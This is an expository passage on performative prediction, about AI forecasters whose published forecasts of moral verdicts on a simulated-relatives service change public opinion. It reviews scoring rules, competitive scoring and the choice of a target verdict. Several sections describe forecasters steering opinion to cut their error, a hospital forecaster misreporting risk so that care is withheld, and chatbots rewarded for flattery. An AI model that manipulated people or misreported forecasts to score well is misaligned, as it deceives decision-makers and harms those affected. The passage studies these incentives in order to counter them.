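Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This would stop a forecaster from adding persuasive arguments to its number, but the number itself could still change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this design works worst on questions where giving an answer makes it come true. One such question is whether to launch a service that people will like only once it exists.

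### Training toward stable forecasts

Developers can also rely on ordinary retraining, which doesn't reward a forecaster for steering. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) recommend stable forecasts for this reason and because they are honest, meaning they match what the forecaster expects to happen after making them.

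Steering can return in other ways. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model might learn to search for high-scoring forecasts by itself, or that competition might eliminate forecasters with worse scores. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once its forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose a company runs copies of its forecaster in many countries where people would become more accepting of the simulation service if it existed. Some copies' forecasts lead to a launch, and acceptance there settles at 60%. Elsewhere the service never launches, and acceptance settles at 20%. Individual verdicts are easier to predict when 80% of people agree than when 60% do, so if the company keeps the copies with the lowest error on those verdicts, it keeps the ones whose forecasts never led to a launch. This selection has the same result as steering, even if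 no copy was designed or trained to influence opinion.

Stable forecasts also move opinion further when they reach more people. If the slope is 0.14 among people who see the forecast, a forecaster that reaches one person in five settles at 45.4% in the usual example, and one that reaches everybody settles at 47.4%. When the AI launches or withdraws services at a cutoff, there may be no stable forecast to train toward. Because verdicts arrive late, each round of retraining also takes years.

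### How far a scoring rule can reward honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Squared error has this property. Strict propriety no longer guarantees honesty when forecasts change outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. When they drew the public's reactions at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast was almost never honest.

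Scoring against a large poll avoids most of this difficulty, as the section on optimal forecasts showed. But many questions about verdicts have a single outcome, such as whether a majority will accept a service in 2036 or whether a legislature will ban it. Below, R(p) is the probability of such an outcome after a forecast of p.

The size of the error depends on the rule. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecast p. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it misses the true probability by

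slope of R × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

Here G′ is the slope of G, and G″ is how fast that slope changes. Under squared error, the miss is the slope of R times the published forecast's distance from 50%, so the incentive to exaggerate is larger for one-sided questions. With a slope of 0.14 and a stable forecast of 85%, the forecaster does best by publishing 91.8%, which moves the true probability to 86.0%. The miss is almost 6 points, compared with less than half a point when the stable forecast is 47.4%.

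Oesterheld and colleagues found that when there are only two possible outcomes, an exponential scoring rule can make the miss as small as one likes. If G′(p) is e^(Kp), the miss is the slope of the response divided by K. In the invented example, with K = 50, the best forecast is 62% and the true probability is then 61%. Under squared error, the best forecast was 100%.

To guarantee this accuracy, the rule penalizes a small misreport at 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as an equally small one at 50%, so an AI trained this way would have little reason to be accurate about evenly divided questions. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the stakes vary exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee. If there are several honest forecasts, this rule also favors the highest one, so a developer who adopted it only to get honest forecasts would introduce a preference for approval.

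With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so adding "undecided" to a yes-or-no question removes the guarantee. In simulations with five outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecasts typically had an error equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

These guarantees also require a limit on the slope of the response function R, so they fail if an AI creates a jump in R by launching services when its forecast reaches a cutoff. The mathematics still holds when verdicts are slow, but a developer who replaces a 20-year outcome with next year's poll rewards honest forecasts of the poll instead of the later outcome. If a few forecasters serve most people, each has a steeper response function and so needs a scoring rule with more extreme stakes.

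### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson describes a hospital where a best-scoring forecast would lead to avoidable deaths. The intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual risk of death | Expected squared error |
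|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| Just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The forecast of exactly 70% scores best because it is as high as it can be without triggering the care that would prove it wrong. It also leads to the most deaths. Retraining does not solve the problem, since the forecasts would keep moving back and forth across the cutoff.

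The hospital could ask for a forecast for each course of action before choosing, but it can check only the forecast for the action it takes. A forecaster could correctly report a 90% risk without extra care and falsely report a 95% risk with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected error would be 0.09. If the forecaster told the truth, the hospital would provide the care and most of the patients would survive, but the forecaster's expected error would be higher, at 0.16.

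Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. Making the outcome easier to predict then improves everyone's raw score equally, so nobody gains from it. A forecaster who lies can also lose to an honest rival. If one forecaster reports the false 95% and another reports the true 20%, a hospital that believes the more favorable forecast will give the care. The liar's expected error is then 0.72 and the rival's is 0.16.

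Hudson proved that when all forecasters know the true probabilities, this method always leads to the action the decision-maker would prefer if it knew them too. The forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about that action but only a weak one for the others. Hudson also proved that no other scoring rule that treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike does this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

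In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained in the ordinary way steered the decision-maker toward predictable actions. They became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competing models didn't develop this behavior. Competition also removed it from models that had already learned it, sometimes faster than training them on outcomes they couldn't affect did.

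This method works better than the other remedies for an AI that creates options, because it is designed for forecasts that someone will act on. A company could ask two forecasters how people would judge the simulation service if it launched and if it didn't. If one understated how accepting people would be after a launch, hoping the company would stay with the case that is easier to predict, the other could profit by correcting the forecast.

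Separate forecasts for each action account for the company's reaction, but not for readers' reactions. Zero-sum scoring can help with those too. Suppose two forecasters publish figures in the invented example and the public reacts to their average. Under zero-sum scoring, if neither can gain by changing its figure alone, both publish the stable 60%. Under ordinary scoring, they would each publish 70%. This calculation extends Hudson's result and works only if the slope of R is below 1.

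| Method | Published forecast | Acceptance that results |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on individual verdicts | 100% | 80% |
| Exponential scoring rule | 62% | 61% |
| Retraining, or two forecasters in zero-sum competition | 60% | 60% |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | 45% | 52.5% |

The last method moves opinion least, and its forecast matches what people thought beforehand, but its published figure is wrong by 7.5 points. The methods in the middle two rows are accurate or nearly so because they account for the change in opinion they cause.

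Competition is less reliable when forecasters have different information or make mistakes, and Hudson's proofs assume that they do neither. If two forecasters each typically miss by 10 points, independently and without bias, a company that always believes the more favorable forecast will overestimate acceptance by between 5 and 6 points on average. Hudson shows that with exactly two forecasters, a company can use the average of their forecasts instead if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Neither approach helps with errors that the forecasters share, and neither forecaster can profit from correcting them. Such errors are common in AI models' judgments of social norms.

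Even a monopolist could train its forecaster with this method, because the competitors in Hudson's experiments were copies of one model. But the monopolist would have to want honest forecasts, since a zero-sum score doesn't offset the money the company earns when people approve of its products. If two forecasters disagree about how a generation raised with simulated grandparents will judge the service, their forecasts can't be scored until that generation has grown up.

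## Which verdict the forecast should aim at

Even a perfectly honest forecaster can report only what people will think, not whether they are right. Performative stability and performative optimality don't show whether people are right either, because both depend only on the size of the prediction error. If someone swapped the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and replaced every forecast p with 1 − p, the errors would stay the same, since (y − p)² = ((1 − y) − (1 − p))². The relabeled forecasts would be stable or optimal exactly when the originals were. The formulas also leave out the option being judged, so a vaccine and a method of torture with the same response function would have the same stable and optimal forecasts.

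Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts of social events are often undesirable. A developer can't avoid this problem by aiming only for accuracy. Góis and colleagues point out that when predictions are influential enough, several different forecasts could each prove accurate, with some leading to much better outcomes for people than others. A developer who ignores this difference still helps bring about one of those outcomes, and Góis and colleagues argue that ignoring such side effects may do more harm than considering them.

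Someone therefore has to decide which verdict the forecast should predict. For the simulation service, acceptance might be 45% before any influence, 70% after people have lived with the service, and 55% after informed reflection. The forecast could instead predict the outcome of a fair procedure, which might be a law that allows the service only if the dead person consented in writing.

### When an AI changes the people who judge it

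Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice for a single person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts step by step. In a state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. In their version, the score also depends on θ, which here stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ.

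A way of acting is optimal with respect to θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all steps. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Bob would never want this beforehand, though he would always want it once converted.

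The numbers don't show which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the AI were persuading Bob to exercise, for instance, most people would probably side with the later Bob.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for the AI, which differ in whose evaluation counts. Each could either encourage influence that people may not want or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could reach rates the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction.

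The same rule applies to the two publics from the discussion of launches if a majority's verdict stands in for a person's preferences. After a published forecast of 50%, 35% of the warming public accept the service if it doesn't exist and 55% if it does. For the souring public, the figures are 55% and 45%. The rule blocks both launches, because a majority of the warming public would object beforehand and a majority of the souring public would object afterward. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between acting only where the benefit is unambiguous, which often means not acting, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of getting it wrong.

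In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses "performative target shift" for the underlying problem that an AI's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. For example, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let AI act on its own. This differs from performative prediction, in which a model changes its data rather than the standard for judging it. For a forecaster of moral verdicts, the data and the standard are the same, because the forecaster predicts the acceptance share, which a company might also cite to show that launching the service was right.

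### The verdict before any influence

One solution is to fix the standard in advance, as Großmann recommends. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, a standard based on consequences would condemn an invention that had looked harmless at the time. Negligence law avoids this hindsight by judging people by what they could have known when they acted. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) make the related argument that software for predicting whether defendants will reoffend should rely only on causes that would operate whatever it predicted.

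For moral verdicts, this target requires a survey taken before anyone publishes a forecast, or a panel that never sees one. Both become harder to get as AI spreads. People who have seen no forecast about the simulation service may still have discussed grief with a chatbot, and in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a chatbot changed people's views on policies it had never mentioned. Even an uninfluenced verdict may not be settled, since people contradict their own answers when nobody is trying to persuade them.

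The target also favors whatever people already think. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, serving those preferences will mean keeping him a conspiracy theorist, and converting him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues consider using the preferences people would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but not for the AI helping people think better than they would have alone.

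### Holding people to old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that an AI loyal to people's past values can hold them back. In their model, a person's values move toward the values that suit current conditions at a rate w, and toward the AI's picture of the person with a strength α. The AI updates that picture at a rate λ. If conditions change steadily, the person's values trail behind by

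(α + λ)/(λw) steps.

With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind. Without the AI's influence, the lag would be 20 steps, and stronger influence always makes it longer.

The person may not notice that they are falling behind the world, because the AI's picture of them is ten steps out of date however strongly the AI influences them. The AI therefore seems as well attuned to someone 40 steps behind the world as to someone 20 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which people keep using an AI that agrees with them while both lose touch with the world.

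If current conditions also depend on what everyone values, society as a whole changes more slowly, an effect called double stagnation. If institutions adapted to people's values as fast as people adapt to conditions, norms would change at half the pace set by outside forces, and the AI's influence at the default settings would reduce that to a third.

A forecaster that kept publishing an old verdict could have a similar effect, because the outdated figure would pull opinion back toward the past.

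The model's weak point is its assumption that people do best to adopt the values suited to current conditions. If opinion were drifting toward a mistake, the same lag would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues make no claim about which values are morally right, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. But they propose that the AI reduce its influence and learn faster when people's values no longer suit conditions. The simulation service could apply this remedy only if the AI already knew which verdict suits the times.

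### The verdict after living with the option

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to hate it. People sometimes have to live with a choice before they can judge it well. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argued in 2014 that some experiences change people's values and give them knowledge they couldn't have had beforehand. Talking to a simulated parent might be such an experience.

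To forecast this verdict, an AI needs surveys from years after the launch, ideally alongside surveys from places without the service. But this target gives the forecaster the most freedom to manipulate people. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the AI can gain by changing it even when it has a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate answers after reading them. This can reward a chatbot for flattery or hiding information.

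A company could likewise favor options that change its users' standards. If the simulated relatives told users every evening how much comfort they were bringing, the users' later approval of the service would partly reflect that persuasion.

In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value, a compromise that Tomašev and colleagues also discuss. Pettigrew weights how much each self values an outcome, but acceptance shares can roughly illustrate the idea. If 35% accept the service before launch and 55% afterward, the combined share exceeds 50% only if the later verdict gets more than three quarters of the weight, and no survey can show whether it should get that much.

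### The verdict after informed reflection

*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about what AI should do, but not as the final standard. It follows the philosophers John Rawls and Norman Daniels, who held that people reason about morality by adjusting their considered judgments, general principles and background theories to one another.

This target requires answers from people who have heard the main arguments about the simulation service, had time to think, and perhaps met some of its users. Even then, they may disagree. *Justice After Identity* warns that a moderate average can hide groups with incompatible values, so 55% acceptance might not reflect a compromise.

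A more ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can poll these hypothetical people, so developers would have to decide what they would want. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one set of preferences as the correct one is itself a moral judgment.

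An AI can interfere with reflection by supplying the information people reflect on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower people, offers criteria for telling genuine moral learning from distortion. A change of view counts as learning if the person reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. A change that naturally follows from correcting a factual mistake is also legitimate.

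These criteria are useful for judging a conversation, but a forecaster trained to satisfy them could learn to produce the feeling of authenticity. The converted Bob might sincerely say that his new beliefs are his own. Whether a view lasts isn't a reliable test either. Teng and colleagues suggest that moral changes caused by AI may last longer than those caused by ordinary social influence. Their evidence covers only two weeks, but it shows that a view can outlast the conversation that produced it without any sign of careful reflection.

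### The outcome of a fair procedure

People who can't agree on the right verdict may still agree on how to decide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the "true" moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that such principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation and may vary with local customs and the practice in question.

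The relevant data then concern the process, such as who took part, what they heard, and whether the losing side had a real chance to object. A forecaster could predict the result, but the prediction might affect it. If opponents of the simulation service read that a citizens' assembly will almost certainly approve it, some may not bother to testify.

Großmann considers this approach more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a fair process mainly settles whose objectives count and leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Even if an assembly fairly decided what an AI should aim for, the AI might still aim for something else.

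A fair procedure has an advantage over the other targets because it gives people a recognized way to challenge the forecaster's influence. An assembly can ask who paid for the forecast, call other experts and reopen its decision. But a fair assembly can still reach the wrong answer, so its approval makes a launch legitimate without proving that the service is morally acceptable.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

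Whichever target a company chooses, its forecast may help bring about the verdict it predicts, which can make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The developer can say it only made a prediction, and the company can say it only relied on one. Someone would probably investigate a wrong forecast, but a self-fulfilling one matches the later poll, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for mistakes, and people may trust the next forecast more.

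*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people adapted to an AI's predictions, so that even initially arbitrary ones could come true. Over five rounds, 201 people made the same kind of choice and learned what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what the outcome was. The AI followed a fixed policy and did not learn, but someone who saw only the results might have concluded that it was good at predicting people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that self-negating forecasts can instead reduce trust in a model, because people's reactions to a potentially accurate prediction can keep it from coming true.

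Khosrowi and van Basshuysen show how much harm a correct prediction can do. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, who is arrested on a drug charge. Software rates him as likely to reoffend, so a judge gives him five years in prison instead of probation. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills someone. The prediction was right, but probation might have prevented the killing.

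Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also discuss Eric Loomis, a real defendant in Wisconsin. The court said it would have imposed the same sentence whether or not it had considered his risk scores. They reply that the relevant question was whether the court would have imposed the same sentence if the scores had been different. Similarly, a company that says it would have launched the simulation service anyway should be asked whether it would have launched after a forecast of 20%.

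Their remedy is for developers to provide a separate prediction for each possible decision. They don't object to all influence from predictions, since a low risk score might keep someone out of a harmful prison, and judges' own predictions can be self-fulfilling too. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, extend responsibility for such effects to regulators and policymakers as well as the companies that build and use predictive systems.

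Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* considers AI models that would predict what treatment unconscious patients want. In one example, a model predicts that a patient who can still speak prefers radiation, but the patient asks for surgery. The doctor then offers the patient gruesome pictures of surgical accidents, because the patient's answer lowers the model's accuracy score. Sharadin argues that changing people's preferences isn't always wrong, and that a prediction may change them as a side effect, but that it is wrong to change a patient's preferences in order to make a prediction accurate. Developers should therefore have to show that a model has no incentive to do this before they test it on patients.

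Sharadin's distinction closely matches the two solution concepts. Retraining changes opinion as a side effect, because each new forecast takes the latest poll as given. Searching for the performatively optimal forecast is steering, because it uses changes in opinion as a means. But the distinction is little guide to how much opinion changes. Retraining can move opinion a long way, as in the invented example, while steering would barely move it at the average slope measured in experiments.

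### Persuasion in public life

Doctors generally shouldn't try to change what patients want, except in cases such as urging someone to accept a lifesaving treatment. But in politics, changing people's minds is normal. Campaigners, religious leaders and newspapers do it, and many moral improvements would have been impossible without it. Newspapers also publish polls, which may influence opinion. A general ban on shaping moral opinion would therefore be much too broad.

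Sharadin's narrower objection also applies, nearly unchanged, to public opinion. Campaigners try to win people over because they think their cause is right, or at least say so, and opponents can answer their arguments. A forecaster that steers opinion to reduce its error does equally well with 80% rejection or 80% acceptance, so its influence has no justification that could be offered to the people it affects. If the company steers opinion toward approval to sell more, that is ordinary advertising, but presenting it as a neutral forecast would be deceptive.

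Knowing what others accept can still be a good reason to change one's mind. If most neighbors would be upset to hear a simulated voice through the wall, that counts against using one on the balcony. Other people's views can also be evidence about harder questions, such as whether the service wrongs the dead, provided they reached those views independently. In the invented example, 15 of the 60 points of acceptance exist only because of the forecasts, so that quarter of the agreement shouldn't count as further evidence that the service is acceptable.

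The comparison with criminal justice is weaker in one way, because the public can ignore a forecast, which Terrell couldn't do with his sentence. But the people most affected by a new option may have little say in the verdict. A child raised with a simulated grandparent didn't choose the service, and a dead person can't object to it. Separate forecasts for launching and not launching would help here too, especially if they showed the expected verdicts of the most affected groups.

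### Should institutions look for an equilibrium?

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think research on performative prediction treats the influence of models as a technical problem to solve. They argue from fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy that this influence is a permanent condition of using models in institutions. They recommend "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking." Choosing what a model should achieve is a political decision, and the people responsible must keep revisiting it because the model changes the situation in which they made it.

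This criticism is especially strong for moral verdicts. When a forecast of 60% approval is stable, the 40% who object may still have the better argument. Research might later show that simulated relatives harm grieving children. If officials treated stability as settling the question, they would stop listening to objections once the forecast became accurate.

The best reply is that an auditor can check stability with one good poll, whereas an institution can claim for years to be engaging with critics without changing anything. De Unánue and Sobrino themselves use performative stability when explaining how to evaluate a model that keeps changing its own data. They combine it with continuous monitoring and governing bodies that can revise the model's objectives.

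They judge a model by whether it has the effects its institution wants, compared with what the institution did before, and they add that whose wishes count is a political question. A company that sells simulated relatives wants approval, so it would count a forecaster that steered the public toward approval as a success. People who don't profit from the service would therefore need some of the power to revise the forecaster's objectives.
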